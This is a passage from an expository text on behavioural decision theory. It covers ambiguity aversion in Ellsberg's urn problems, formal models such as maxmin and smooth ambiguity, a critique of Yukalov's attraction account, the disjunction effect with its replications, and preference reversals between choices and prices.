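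One argument on Raiffa's side is that you can toss a coin to choose which colour to bet on. If a proportion p of the balls in the unknown urn are red, your chance of winning from it is then 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever the urn contains, so it is as good as the known urn. But this works only for someone who is free to choose the colour, and only until the coin lands. After that, the person holds an ordinary bet on, say, red from the unknown urn, and an ambiguity-averse person would still like to exchange it for a bet on the known urn.

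Ellsberg defends the choices of a person who has a best estimate of the odds but little confidence in it. Such a person may also consider how bad the odds could reasonably be, and prefer a bet that does not depend much on the estimate. An advocate of Savage's axioms will object that this counts the bad possibilities twice, because the estimate already includes them. The cautious person replies that they would back their best guess if the stakes were pennies, but want some protection against being wrong when the stakes are large.

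Ellsberg did not find this reply compelling, and said that discussions with the economist Thomas Schelling had raised doubts for him. But he saw no obvious reason why cautious people would do worse in the long run. He also noticed that, as a side effect, their rule favours familiar practices over innovations, since the odds of an innovation are harder to judge.

### How common ambiguity aversion is

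Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, measured the preference in money. He gave 104 people at the University of British Columbia a bet on each of several urns of ten balls, with a prize of 2 Canadian dollars, and let them pick the winning colour. They stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A computer then drew a random price and bought the bet at that price if it was higher than theirs. Otherwise they played the bet. Under these rules, someone who follows expected utility theory gains nothing by misstating a price.

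The average price was $1.06 for the known urn and $0.88 for the unknown one. The median person asked 10 cents less for the unknown urn, so at least half were ambiguity averse. Another 23 gave both urns the same price, which leaves at most 29 who valued the unknown urn more. With 38 new people and a $20 prize, the averages were $8.37 and $6.66, and only 5 gave both urns the same price.

Because people chose their own colour, they had no reason to suspect that Halevy had filled the unknown urn against them. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, had a participant draw the unknown urn's two balls, unseen, from a bag of twelve, so that the experimenters did not know its contents either. With a €50 prize, 85 of 115 students valued the known and unknown bets differently. Training in mathematics did not make this less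 common, as 80% of the engineering students from an elite school did so, compared with 63% of students from other fields.

People will also give up something for known odds. Ellsberg reported that many still bet on red from the known urn when it held 49 red balls and 51 black, and Jabarian (2022) found people choosing risky bets over ambiguous ones even when the risky bets were objectively worse.

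Some kinds of choice show the preference less clearly. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested all the axioms of Savage's theory together and found that individuals' choices were as consistent with expected utility when probabilities were unknown as when they were known. Other theories had more room to improve on expected utility when probabilities were unknown, and people differed a great deal.

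Ambiguity aversion fades in several situations and sometimes reverses:

- **Judging one urn alone.** Craig Fox and Tversky found in 1995 that people who priced both bets valued the known urn more, but that prices did not differ significantly when people were not comparing the two. In their view, ambiguity bothers people when something reminds them that they could know more, an idea they called comparative ignorance. Halevy suggests another reading, that a price for a single unfamiliar bet is rather arbitrary and a comparison helps people work out what they prefer. An experiment by Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin fits Fox and Tversky's idea better. Bets whose odds nobody could know were less attractive than bets with known odds, but more attractive than bets whose odds were merely unknown to the chooser.
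- **Unlikely gains.** Aversion tends to grow with the chance of winning. Martin Kocher, Amrei Lahno and Stefan Trautmann, in *Ambiguity Aversion Is Not Universal* (2018), tested more than 500 people and found the usual aversion for gains of moderate likelihood. For less likely gains, people were neutral or even preferred the ambiguous bet.
- **Losses.** The same experiment also found neutrality or a preference for ambiguity when the bets involved losses.
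- **Learning.** Ellsberg let people imagine having drawn two balls from the unknown urn, one red and one black, or four balls, two of each. They became a little less reluctant to bet on it but would still pay much less for it than for the known urn.

### Three formal answers

Economists have built theories that allow for ambiguity aversion by dropping the assumption that a person's choices all rest on a single set of probabilities. In the examples below, winning has a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0, so a bet with known odds is worth its probability of winning.

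Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. In this theory, a person considers a set of possible probabilities, values each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set, and chooses the bet with the highest value. In the three-colour urn, the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3. "Red" is worth 1/3 and "black" is worth 0, since there may be no black balls. "Red or yellow" is worth 1/3, since there may be no yellow balls, and "black or yellow" is worth 2/3. The person therefore chooses "red" over "black" and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as most people do.

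Taking the worst case over every possible urn is extreme. In the two-urn problem it makes the unknown urn worth nothing, so the person would rather have a known 1% chance of winning. Ellsberg's own, milder rule took a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case. Suppose the best estimate is that all three colours are equally likely, and its weight is 1/4. "Black" is then worth 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 0 ≈ 0.08, and "red or yellow" is worth 1/4 × 2/3 + 3/4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.42. These are below the values of the alternatives, 0.33 for "red" and 0.67 for "black or yellow", so the popular choices remain the same. If a sample of balls raises the person's confidence and the weight on the best estimate rises to 3/4, the two values become 0.25 and 0.58, much closer to those of the alternatives. Ellsberg's rule is the same as maxmin with a narrower set of probabilities, from 1/12 to 7/12 for black when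 the weight is 1/4.

Schmeidler's other 1989 theory, Choquet expected utility, is named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet and replaces probabilities with weights that do not have to add up to 1. For the unknown urn in the two-urn problem, red and black might each have a weight of 0.4, while "red or black" has a weight of 1. A bet on either colour is then worth 0.4, against 0.5 for the known urn. The remaining 0.2 goes to whichever outcome is worse. For example, a bet that yields a utility of 1 on red and 0.5 on black is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, compared with 0.75 at even odds. These weights give the same values as maxmin with a probability of red between 0.4 and 0.6. But if red and black each have a weight of 0.6, the person prefers the unknown urn, so the theory can also describe people who seek ambiguity.

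The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, gives probabilities to the possible contents of the urn. Suppose a person thinks the unknown urn is equally likely to be 25% red or 75% red. The expected utility of a bet on red is then 0.25 or 0.75. The person transforms each value with a function φ before averaging. If φ is the square root, the average is (0.5 + 0.866)/2 = 0.683. Squaring this gives 0.467, so the bet is as good as a known 46.7% chance. The same holds for black, so the person prefers the known urn for both colours, even if it holds 49 red balls and 51 black.

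The curvature of φ measures the person's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the person is indifferent between the urns, and if φ is the square, a bet on the unknown urn is as good as a known 56% chance of winning. Learning about the urn narrows the range of contents the person considers possible. If the person now thinks that the urn is either 45% or 55% red, the bet is as good as a known 49.9% chance, so the aversion has almost disappeared.

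### Two-stage lotteries

The smooth model treats the unknown urn as a lottery over urns, followed by a draw from the selected urn. Uzi Segal had proposed a similar two-stage theory in 1987. In his theory, people weight probabilities as in prospect theory, but at each stage instead of first multiplying the probabilities across stages.

Suppose a person thinks that the unknown urn has a 25% chance of being all red, a 25% chance of being all black, and a 50% chance of being half red and half black. The overall chance of drawing red is then one half. Suppose also that the person weights a probability p as p². A bet on red in the known urn is worth 0.5² = 0.25. A bet on red in the unknown urn is worth 1, 0.25 or 0, depending on the urn's contents. It has a 75% chance of being worth at least 0.25 and a 25% chance of being worth 1, so its overall value is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19. The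 person therefore prefers the known urn, even without any special dislike of missing information.

To test this idea, Halevy added two more urns. For one, a ticket drawn at random from eleven, numbered 0 to 10, determined how many of the ten balls would be red. The other was equally likely to hold ten red balls or ten black ones. Both give even odds of drawing red, so anyone who multiplies the probabilities of the two stages should price a bet on either urn the same as a bet on the known urn.

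| Urn | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|
| Known | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| Unknown | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| Eleven tickets | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| All red or all black | $0.95 | $7.74 |

Across both rounds, 23 of the 142 people gave the known urn and the two-stage urns exactly the same price, and 22 of them also gave the unknown urn that price. Of the other 119, only 6 were neutral to ambiguity. Much of this link between pricing the two-stage urns like the known urn and being neutral to ambiguity comes from 17 people who priced everything at exactly half the prize. They may have been calculating expected payoffs or choosing a round number. The link remains statistically significant without them.

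Two patterns were common among individuals but don't show in the averages. In Segal's theory, the all-or-nothing urn is as good as the known one, since its uncertainty is settled in a single stage, and the eleven-ticket urn is worse. Halevy classified 58 people this way. In the smooth model, if people apply φ to stated odds as well, prices should fall as the possible contents become more extreme. With φ as the square root, the known urn is worth 0.5, the eleven-ticket urn 0.42 and the all-or-nothing urn 0.25. Another 58 people fitted this pattern. Halevy had to allow for error in classifying 47 of these 116 people.

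Only one person in the experiment gave the three urns with stated odds the same price and the unknown urn a lower one. Maxmin and Choquet expected utility predict this pattern in their usual form, which assumes that people follow expected utility whenever the odds are stated. The result does not count against versions of the two theories that make no prediction about two-stage lotteries.

If people dislike the unknown urn only because they fail to multiply probabilities, ambiguity aversion begins to look like an arithmetic error. Abdellaoui and his co-authors repeated the test with 115 students and found a much looser link between ambiguity aversion and failure to multiply. Of the 30 students who were neutral to ambiguity, 17 priced the two-stage lotteries inconsistently. In the whole sample, 17 students priced them consistently, and 4 of these were averse to ambiguity. All 4 were among the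 11 engineers who multiplied correctly, so some mathematically trained people are averse to ambiguity even when their arithmetic is correct.

*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) tested students and policy makers and found that most of them multiplied stated probabilities correctly when the two-stage lotteries were simple enough. Ambiguity aversion was associated with a dislike of two-stage uncertainty, but the association was much stronger when one of the stages had no stated odds. Failing to multiply probabilities may therefore contribute to Ellsberg's pattern, but it does not seem to be the whole cause.

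### The attraction account's numbers

Yukalov applies the formula p = f + q to the two-urn problem. Here p without brackets stands for the portion of red balls in the unknown urn. With money as utility and β at 0, a bet on red has an expected utility of 0.5 from the known urn and p from the unknown one, so the utility factors are

- known urn: 1/(1 + 2p)
- unknown urn: 2p/(1 + 2p)

The quality formula cannot pick the more attractive urn, because one probability is missing. If we fill in one half, both urns have a quality of √30 ≈ 5.5 and the same number of gains. Yukalov relies instead on his verbal principle of uncertainty aversion, which makes the unknown urn the less attractive one. Adding and subtracting 0.25 gives the predicted shares for a bet on red:

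- known urn: (5 + 2p)/(4(1 + 2p))
- unknown urn: (6p − 1)/(4(1 + 2p))

For a bet on black, 1 − p replaces p. If half the balls in the unknown urn are red, the account predicts that 75% will choose the known urn, whether they bet on red or black. Yukalov does not calculate predictions for the three-colour urn, but if black and yellow are equally likely, the same steps give 75% choosing "red" and 75% choosing "black or yellow".

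These predictions are reasonable for the standard problem. If everyone in Halevy's first round had chosen the urn they priced higher, and those who priced the urns equally had split evenly, between 61% and 89% would have chosen the known urn.

When the fraction p of red balls is below one sixth, the predicted share of people choosing the unknown urn is negative. At p = 0.1 it is −8% and the known urn's share is 108%, so the two shares have to be set to 0% and 100%. For a bet on black, the same happens when p is above five sixths. Yukalov points out that the known urn's share is always larger, and concludes that there is no paradox for any p.

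That conclusion depends on what p means. If p is the actual proportion of red balls, it cannot affect the choice, because the chooser does not know it. Yet the formula would predict different results for two experimenters who filled their urns differently, even if they described them in the same words to similar people. It also predicts that 58% will bet on red from the known urn when every ball in the other urn is red, though people who knew this would never do so.

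It makes more sense to read p as the chooser's estimate. Most people are indifferent between red and black in the unknown urn, so their estimate is one half. The utility factors are then equal, and the formula reduces to 50% plus or minus 25%. The size of the effect therefore comes only from the quarter law, and its direction only from the principle of uncertainty aversion.

### Explanation or restatement

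Yukalov supports the principle of uncertainty aversion partly by calling the preference for known risks over unknown ones typical human behaviour, which is what the Ellsberg problem shows. Saying that people avoid the unknown urn because they find unknown odds unattractive adds little without separate evidence of the feeling, such as measures of arousal or brain activity. Predicting something new can also justify the principle.

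The quarter law predicts when most people should switch to the unknown urn. Suppose the known urn contains fewer and fewer red balls while people still estimate that the unknown urn is half red. If x is the fraction of red balls in the known urn, that urn's utility factor is x/(x + 0.5), and the predicted share of people choosing it stays above one half until x falls to 1/6. So most people should still bet on red from the known urn when only 20% of its balls are red. Ellsberg observed that people switch at some point, but Halevy's prices suggest that they switch much earlier. The average price of a bet on the unknown urn was about 80% of the price for the known urn, so if prices rise in proportion to the chance of winning, the unknown urn was worth roughly a known 40% chance. The quarter law gives a plausible split when the urns are otherwise equal, but it makes the feeling far too strong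 when people have to pay for certainty about the odds.

Cases in which people seek ambiguity are a harder test. In one such case, one urn holds ten balls of each of ten colours, and another holds the same colours in an unknown mix. A bet on one colour has a 10% chance of winning in the known urn, and someone with no reason to favour any colour would estimate the same chance for the unknown urn. The utility factors are equal and uncertainty aversion applies as before, so the account again predicts that 75% of people will choose the known urn. But for gains this unlikely, people are often neutral or prefer the unknown urn. This could be because the unknown urn now arouses hope instead of fear, but the principle does not predict when that happens.

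A model that Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth proposed in 1985, which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) applies to the Ellsberg urns, does predict the change. The person starts from an estimate p and adjusts it by imagining higher and lower values:

adjusted p = p + θ(1 − p − p^β)

θ is the amount of ambiguity and β, which has nothing to do with Yukalov's belief parameter, is the person's attitude towards it. When p is large there is more room to imagine lower values, and when p is small there is more room to imagine higher ones. With θ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, an estimate of 0.5 falls to 0.48, so the person avoids the unknown urn. An estimate of 0.1 rises to 0.16, so the same person prefers the unknown urn with ten colours. The two parameters have to come from data, but one pair of values covers both cases. Einhorn and Hogarth's explanation is also about imagination more than emotion.

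The attraction account's principles conflict when people face losses. Suppose they lose $100 if they draw a red ball from either urn. A general dislike of uncertainty makes the known urn more attractive, so 75% of people should choose it. Yukalov and Sornette's 2009 rule makes the less certain loss more attractive. If unknown odds count as less certain, 75% should choose the unknown urn, which is closer to what Kocher and his co-authors found. Both rules appeal to emotion and use the quarter law, so the observed choices are needed to decide between them.

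The account does better with comparative ignorance. Attraction factors add up to zero, so one urn can be repulsive only in comparison with something else, and Yukalov says that attractiveness depends on the set of alternatives. This fits the finding that ambiguity aversion weakens when people judge a single urn. But the account predicts choices between options, not the value of one option, so it doesn't predict what price people would put on that urn.

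It is less helpful for explaining learning. In Yukalov and Yukalova's network, attraction factors shrink as agents gain information, which resembles what happened when Ellsberg's respondents imagined drawing a few balls. But the formula measures information by how much one agent's choice probabilities differ from another's. A person acting alone gains no information in this sense, however many balls they draw from the urn, and neither does a group whose members all start with the same probabilities.

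## The disjunction effect

Savage's businessman buys the property before the election because he would buy it whoever won. But in *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and Shafir described people who would take an option if they knew an event had happened, and also if they knew it had not, but who turn it down while they don't know. A disjunction is an either-or statement, such as "I passed or I failed".

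### The two-step gamble

Tversky and Shafir asked 98 students to imagine that they had just played a gamble with a 50% chance of winning $200 and a 50% chance of losing $100, and to decide whether to play it again. In the first version of the question, they had won. A week later they answered a version in which they had lost, and ten days after that, one in which they would learn the result only after deciding. After a win, 69% chose to play again, and after a loss, 59% did, but only 36% did when they did not know the result.

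No utility function fits a person who plays in both known cases but not in the unknown one. Let u(x) be the utility of being x dollars up overall. Playing after a win requires

0.5u(400) + 0.5u(100) > u(200)

and playing after a loss requires

0.5u(100) + 0.5u(−200) > u(−100)

Someone who does not know the result has an even chance of being in either position, so declining requires

0.5u(200) + 0.5u(−100) > 0.25u(400) + 0.5u(100) + 0.25u(−200)

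Halving the first two inequalities and adding them gives the opposite of the third.

The three shares do not prove that anybody violated the sure-thing principle. Suppose that half of a group would play again only if they knew they had won, and the other half only if they knew they had lost. Then 50% play after a win, 50% play after a loss and nobody plays without knowing the result, yet nobody violates the principle. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025) give this example in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability* and calculate the minimum share who should play without knowing the result. If 69% play after a win and 59% after a loss, at least 69 + 59 − 100 = 28% must play in both cases, and the principle requires these people to play when they don't know the result too. The observed 36% is above that minimum.

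The students' individual answers do show violations. Of the 40 who played after both a win and a loss, 26 declined when they did not know the outcome. Another 4 declined after both a win and a loss but played when they did not know. In total, 30 of the 98 students violated the sure-thing principle.

These 30 may not be a distinct type of person, however. Of the 40 students who played in both cases where they knew the result, 35% played when they did not know it, as did 36% of the other 58. All eight possible patterns of answers were about as common as they would be if each student's three answers were independent. The data therefore look as though every student had roughly the same chance of playing, which fell to about a third when they did not know the result.

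### Paying to wait

In Tversky and Shafir's other problem, students imagined that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a very cheap Christmas holiday in Hawaii. The offer would expire the next day. Some read that they had passed and some that they had failed, while others would get their result only the day after the offer expired. They could buy the holiday, not buy it, or pay a non-refundable $5 to keep the price for two days. Each version went to a separate group of 66 or 67 students. Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, report all three answers:

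| Answer | Passed | Failed | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 54% | 57% | 32% |
| Do not buy | 16% | 12% | 7% |
| Pay $5 to wait | 30% | 31% | 61% |

A student who would buy the holiday whether they passed or failed gains nothing by waiting for the result. To find out how many students' choices depended on the result, Tversky and Shafir gave another 123 students both the "passed" and the "failed" versions and asked whether they would buy in each case. Only a third gave different answers to the two versions, whereas 61% of the students who did not know their result had chosen to pay to wait for it.

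That comparison overstates the effect. About 30% of students paid to wait even when they already knew their result, so they must have had other reasons, such as wanting time to think. If everyone in the third whose decision depended on the result paid, and 30% of the rest paid for other reasons, the total would be about 53%. The observed 61% is not clearly higher than that in a sample of only 66 students. Some students may also have misjudged what they would do. *Paying For Confidence* suggests they may have expected to choose differently after passing than after failing because their reasons for going would differ.

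### A missing reason

Tversky and Shafir explain the effect by proposing that people want a definite reason to act. A student who has passed the exam can take the holiday as a reward, and one who has failed can take it as a consolation and a chance to recover. A student who does not know the result has no clear reason to go. Similarly, a student who has won $200 can play again without ending up behind, and one who has lost $100 can try to win it back. A student who does not know whether they won or lost can't settle on either reason.

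Tversky and Shafir tested this explanation by adding $400 to both results of the first gamble, so that players had won either $600 or $300. Players then had the same reason to play again in both cases, since nobody could end up behind. They divided 171 people into three groups and found that uncertainty about the result did not put people off playing again. The share who played again was 69% among those who knew they had won $300, 75% among those who knew they had won $600, and 73% among those who did not know which they had won.

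Tversky and Shafir found that the effect also disappears once people are aware of what they would choose given each outcome, which is why they had spread the three versions of the gamble over 17 days. In the Allais problem, by contrast, many people keep their choices after reading the argument against them.

Tversky and Shafir also offered an explanation based on prospect theory, in which people who don't know the result of the first gamble judge the second as if they were starting from zero. With Tversky and Kahneman's typical values, the payoff is raised to the power 0.88 and losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. Without probability weighting, playing is then better than declining by about 20 units after a win and 39 after a loss, but worse by 12 when the result is unknown. The advantage in the known cases grows with the stakes, but Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos, in *The Disjunction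 Effect in two-stage simulated gambles*, found that people played less often as the stakes rose.

The prisoner's dilemma provides the strongest evidence of the three. Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through uncertainty* describes people who betray the other player when they know that player's move, whatever it is, but cooperate when they don't know it. In their experiment, which Yukalov uses to illustrate the liking for cooperation, subjects played on a computer for real payoffs, each time against a different unknown player. By a rule that Gelastopoulos and Le Mens derive, if everyone obeyed the sure-thing principle, the share cooperating without knowing the other's move could be at most the sum of the shares cooperating in the two known cases, 3 + 16 = 19%. It was 37%, so the shares alone show that some subjects violated the principle. Shafir and Tversky suggest that the reasons for competing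 seem stronger when the other player has already moved and the payoff depends only on oneself.

### Replications

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect with the gamble. In *The Disjunction Effect*, Kuhberger, Komunska and Perner (2001) ran four experiments, including one with the original sums converted to Austrian schillings and one with real money, and found no significant effect in any. Lambdin and Burdsal (2007) argued that only people who would play after both a win and a loss can test the principle. Of the 21 such people in their study, 9 declined when they did not know the result. The table gives the share of people who played again. For the later studies, these shares come from answer patterns tabulated by Broekaert and colleagues. The last column compares the share for an unknown result with the average of the shares for a known win and a known loss.

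| Experiment | People | After a win | After a loss | Not known | Difference from average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir, same people | 98 | 69% | 59% | 36% | −28 |
| Tversky and Shafir, separate groups | 213 | 69% | 57% | 38% | −25 |
| Kuhberger and colleagues, smaller sums | 35 | 80% | 37% | 43% | −16 |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 55 | 64% | 47% | 38% | −17 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, random order | 94 | 45% | 66% | 60% | +5 |
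| Broekaert and colleagues, known results first | 407 | 60% | 73% | 67% | +1 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown results first | 415 | 58% | 65% | 70% | +9 |

Broekaert and his co-authors ran their experiments online with imaginary money. The last three rows are for the original stakes, and the final two cover the 822 of 1,119 participants who passed the attention checks. The researchers found a slight disjunction effect only among the more cautious participants, and only when they answered the questions with known results first. Its statistical significance depended on how the researchers treated ties. When the unknown results came first, the more cautious participants played more often without knowing the result than with either known result.

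The holiday problem has replicated better than the gamble. Ziano and colleagues repeated both problems in 2021 with 890 online participants. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records their outcome as mixed. Knowing the result was more strongly linked to participants' answers in their holiday problem than in the original (0.30 versus 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1), but their gamble did not reproduce the original finding.

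### The attraction account's average

Yukalov takes the average of the two shares observed when the result is known as the utility factor, as he did for the prisoner's dilemma, where he predicted 35% cooperation against the 37% observed. For the gamble, this average is (0.69 + 0.59)/2 = 0.64. He argues that acting under uncertainty is less attractive than waiting passively, so he subtracts 0.25 and predicts that 39% will play, against the 36% observed. For the holiday, the average is 0.555, and subtracting 0.25 again gives a prediction that 31% will buy, against the 32% observed.

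These are impressive matches for a method that fits no parameters to the data. But the average share of informed people who choose an option is not the share who would choose it on its usefulness alone. In the example from Gelastopoulos and Le Mens, the average is 50% and nobody plays without knowing the result, so the attraction factor would be −0.5, even though the people in the example follow expected utility theory and their choices need no emotional explanation.

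Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, object to the same average for a different reason. Using it assumes that everyone who does not know the other prisoner's move is still certain of one move or the other. If people can be unsure, the observed figures do not conflict with ordinary probability. For example, if 10% of players are certain the other will betray, 10% are certain the other will cooperate and 80% are unsure, the overall betrayal rate is the observed 63% when 56% of the unsure players betray. However, their model can reproduce any three betrayal rates strictly between 0 and 1, so its fit does not explain why unsure players betray less often.

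The replications are a bigger problem for the attraction account. It predicts a drop of 25 points whenever people face such a gamble without knowing the result. That is close to what Tversky and Shafir found, but roughly 8 or 9 points too large for the two small studies that followed. For Broekaert's three groups, it predicts that 31%, 42% and 36% will play, but 60%, 67% and 70% did. If the effect is absent, the account can't explain why, because it has no rule for when the feeling should be absent. It also fails for the version in which players had won either $300 or $600. An average of 72% played when they knew which amount they had won, so the account predicts 47% when they didn't know, but 73% played.

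### Who decides which option is attractive

In the holiday problem, Yukalov reports that 68% of students "refused" the holiday when they did not know their result, but this figure combines the 7% who refused with the 61% who paid to wait. His figures for the known results combine the same two answers. Outright refusal was less common among students who did not know their result (7%) than among those who had passed (16%) or failed (12%). Most of the students in his 68% paid to keep the holiday available, so their answers are poor evidence that they found it unattractive.

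For three options, the account's own method gives attraction factors of 3/8, 0 and −3/8, which are added to the average shares for the known results. Those shares are 55.5% for buying, 14% for refusing and 30.5% for waiting. If waiting is the most attractive option and buying the least, the account predicts 18% buying, 14% refusing and 68% waiting. The observed shares were 32%, 7% and 61%. If refusing is instead the most attractive, because it is the most passive, the account predicts that 52% will refuse. The close match for the holiday therefore depends on combining three answers into two.

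The verbal principles can also lead to opposite predictions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates risks the worst payoff, so a dislike of uncertainty could make betrayal more attractive. Subtracting 0.25 from the utility factor of 0.095, instead of adding it, would then give a negative share, so the prediction would be 0% cooperating rather than 35%. Yukalov assumes that the liking for cooperation prevails, which fits the data, but his account gives no reason why it should outweigh the dislike of uncertainty.

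For the gamble, a verbal principle is not even necessary, because the payoffs and probabilities are all known and the lottery quality can decide. Counting both rounds, the options when the result is unknown are

- play: {$400, 0.25 | $100, 0.5 | −$200, 0.25}
- decline: {$200, 0.5 | −$100, 0.5}

With money as utility, playing has a quality of about 1,016 and not playing about 548, so playing is more attractive. This holds for any base above 0, not just 30. The expected payoffs are $100 for playing and $50 for not playing, which give playing a utility factor of 0.67. The method therefore predicts that 92% will play when the first result is unknown, 31% after a win and 92% after a loss. In the original experiment, the shares were 36%, 69% and 59%, respectively. Yukalov gets close to the 36% only by taking the utility factor from the students' other answers and replacing his formula with a verbal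 principle.

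## Preference reversal between choosing and pricing

The earlier problems set one choice against another. In a preference reversal, a person's choice between two lotteries conflicts with the prices the same person puts on them. Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler discussed this pair in 1990:

- the likely win: {4, 8/9 | 0, 1/9}
- the long shot: {40, 1/9 | 0, 8/9}

When choosing which lottery to play, 71% of people preferred the likely win to the long shot. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each lottery, 67% of the same people put a higher price on the long shot. So at least 38% (71 + 67 − 100) preferred the likely win but priced the long shot higher.

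Expected utility theory rules out reversals between choices and selling prices, whatever the utility function u. If a person has wealth w, their lowest selling price s for a lottery makes u(w + s) equal to the expected utility of keeping the lottery. The lottery they prefer has the higher expected utility, so it must also have the higher selling price. With buying prices, some utility functions allow reversals, because a person who pays for a lottery has less wealth when they play it.

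### The first experiments

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic expected to find reversals before they ran their experiments, because their earlier work had suggested that people attend mostly to probabilities when they choose and to amounts of money when they name a price. For *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they built pairs of bets with roughly equal expected payoffs. One pair consisted of a 99% chance of winning $4 (otherwise losing $1) and a 33% chance of winning $16 (otherwise losing $2).

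In the first experiment, 173 students made imaginary choices between bets and named selling prices for them about an hour later. Of these students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair in which they had chosen the likely win. Only 29 ever made the opposite reversal. Indifference does not explain the reversals, since the students rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they did not.

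| Experiment | Chose likely win, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced likely win higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary | 43% | 3% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary | 27% | 13% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real play | 32% | 5% |

In the third experiment, the students could win up to $8 on a roulette wheel. They answered each question three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the final one. Afterwards the experimenter interviewed 11 of them and pointed out their reversals. Six changed their answers after a little persuasion, and the experimenter showed the other five how theirs could lose them money. For example, someone might price the long shot at $9 and the likely win at $3, but prefer to play the likely win. The experimenter could sell them the long shot for $9, swap it for the likely win, and buy that back for $3. They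 would have lost $6 and own neither bet, and the experimenter could then repeat the cycle. After hearing about this money pump, three of the five changed their answers and two refused.

Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that, when pricing a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough. One student defended his price for a 7-in-36 chance of 900 points by saying it was less than half of 900. When the experimenter mentioned the odds, he answered, "I'm afraid I wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29". In the first experiment, selling prices were on average $3.56 above the expected payoff for the long shots and 7 cents below it for the likely wins. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* later reported reversals in Las Vegas too, including for bets with a negative expected payoff.

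In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott published an experiment designed to discredit the psychologists' findings as applied to economics. They listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion, a habit of bargaining, and the fact that the earlier experimenters were psychologists. A group of 44 people without incentives priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases in which they had chosen the likely win. The rate was 70% among another 46 people, who knew that one of their decisions, drawn at random, would count for real money. When people had chosen the long shot, they priced the likely win higher in 10% of cases without incentives and 13% with them.

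### Which assumption fails

Someone who chooses the likely win but prices the long shot higher seems to have circular preferences. They prefer the likely win to the long shot, value the long shot the same as its price, prefer that price to the lower price they put on the likely win, and value the likely win the same as that lower price. One explanation is that the preferences really are circular, which violates transitivity. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a regret-based theory of this kind in 1983.

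Preference reversals may also arise because the procedure for eliciting prices fails. In the usual procedure, which Halevy's experiment used, a person states a price for a lottery and sells it if a random offer exceeds that price. In the 1980s, Charles Holt, and Edi Karni with Zvi Safra, pointed out that the stated price is guaranteed to equal the lottery's worth only if the person satisfies the independence axiom. Suppose someone values money linearly, weights a probability p as p², and owns a lottery that pays $10 or nothing on a coin toss. In a direct comparison, they value the lottery at $2.50. But if offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10, and they treat the whole procedure as a single lottery, the best price for them to state is about $3.82.

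The remaining possibility is that choosing and pricing do not reveal the same preference. Economists call the assumption that they do "procedure invariance".

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these explanations. They added a sure sum to each pair and asked people to choose between the sum and each of the lotteries. Consider someone who chose the likely win over the long shot but priced the long shot at $9 and the likely win at $3, and let the sure sum be $5. There are three possible faults:

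- Someone who takes the long shot over the $5, and the $5 over the likely win, has circular preferences, and the prices match the choices.
- Someone who takes the $5 over the long shot has overpriced the long shot, having asked $9 for it.
- Someone who takes the likely win over the $5 has underpriced the likely win, having asked only $3 for it.

Only 10% of the reversals that Tversky and colleagues could classify in this way were circular. In 66% the person had overpriced the long shot, in 6% they had underpriced the likely win, and in 18% they had done both. Failures of independence could not explain the result either, because the researchers used the prices only to rank the lotteries. When a pricing answer counted for real money, the person played whichever lottery they had priced higher, with no random offer.

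They argue that payoffs carry more weight in pricing than in choosing because a price and a payoff are both amounts of money. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, give a related account based on how hard options are to compare. An 8/9 chance of $4 is easy to compare with sure sums because it is almost a sure $4. A 1/9 chance of $40 is harder to compare with them, and when people are unsure of a lottery's value, their prices move towards the middle of the range of possible prices, which is far too high for this lottery. If so, reversals should disappear when people express a lottery's value as a probability of winning a fixed prize instead of a sum of money. Shubatt and Yang reproduced the usual reversals with money, and in the aggregate the reversals vanished with probabilities.

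### Could it be noise?

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether careless answers could explain their results. They assumed that a fraction p of the true preferences were for the likely win and that people misreported them at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. To fit the answers in the first experiment, p(1 − p) would have to be about 0.29, but it cannot exceed 0.25.

That test assumes that everybody has the same error rates. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Suppose half of a group prefers the likely win, always chooses it, and prices it higher 60% of the time. The other half prefers the long shot, chooses it 60% of the time, and always prices it higher. Then 70% choose the likely win and only 30% price it higher, although everybody has a stable preference and usually expresses it in both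 tasks. If error rates can differ between people and tasks, noise can produce a gap of up to 50 percentage points.

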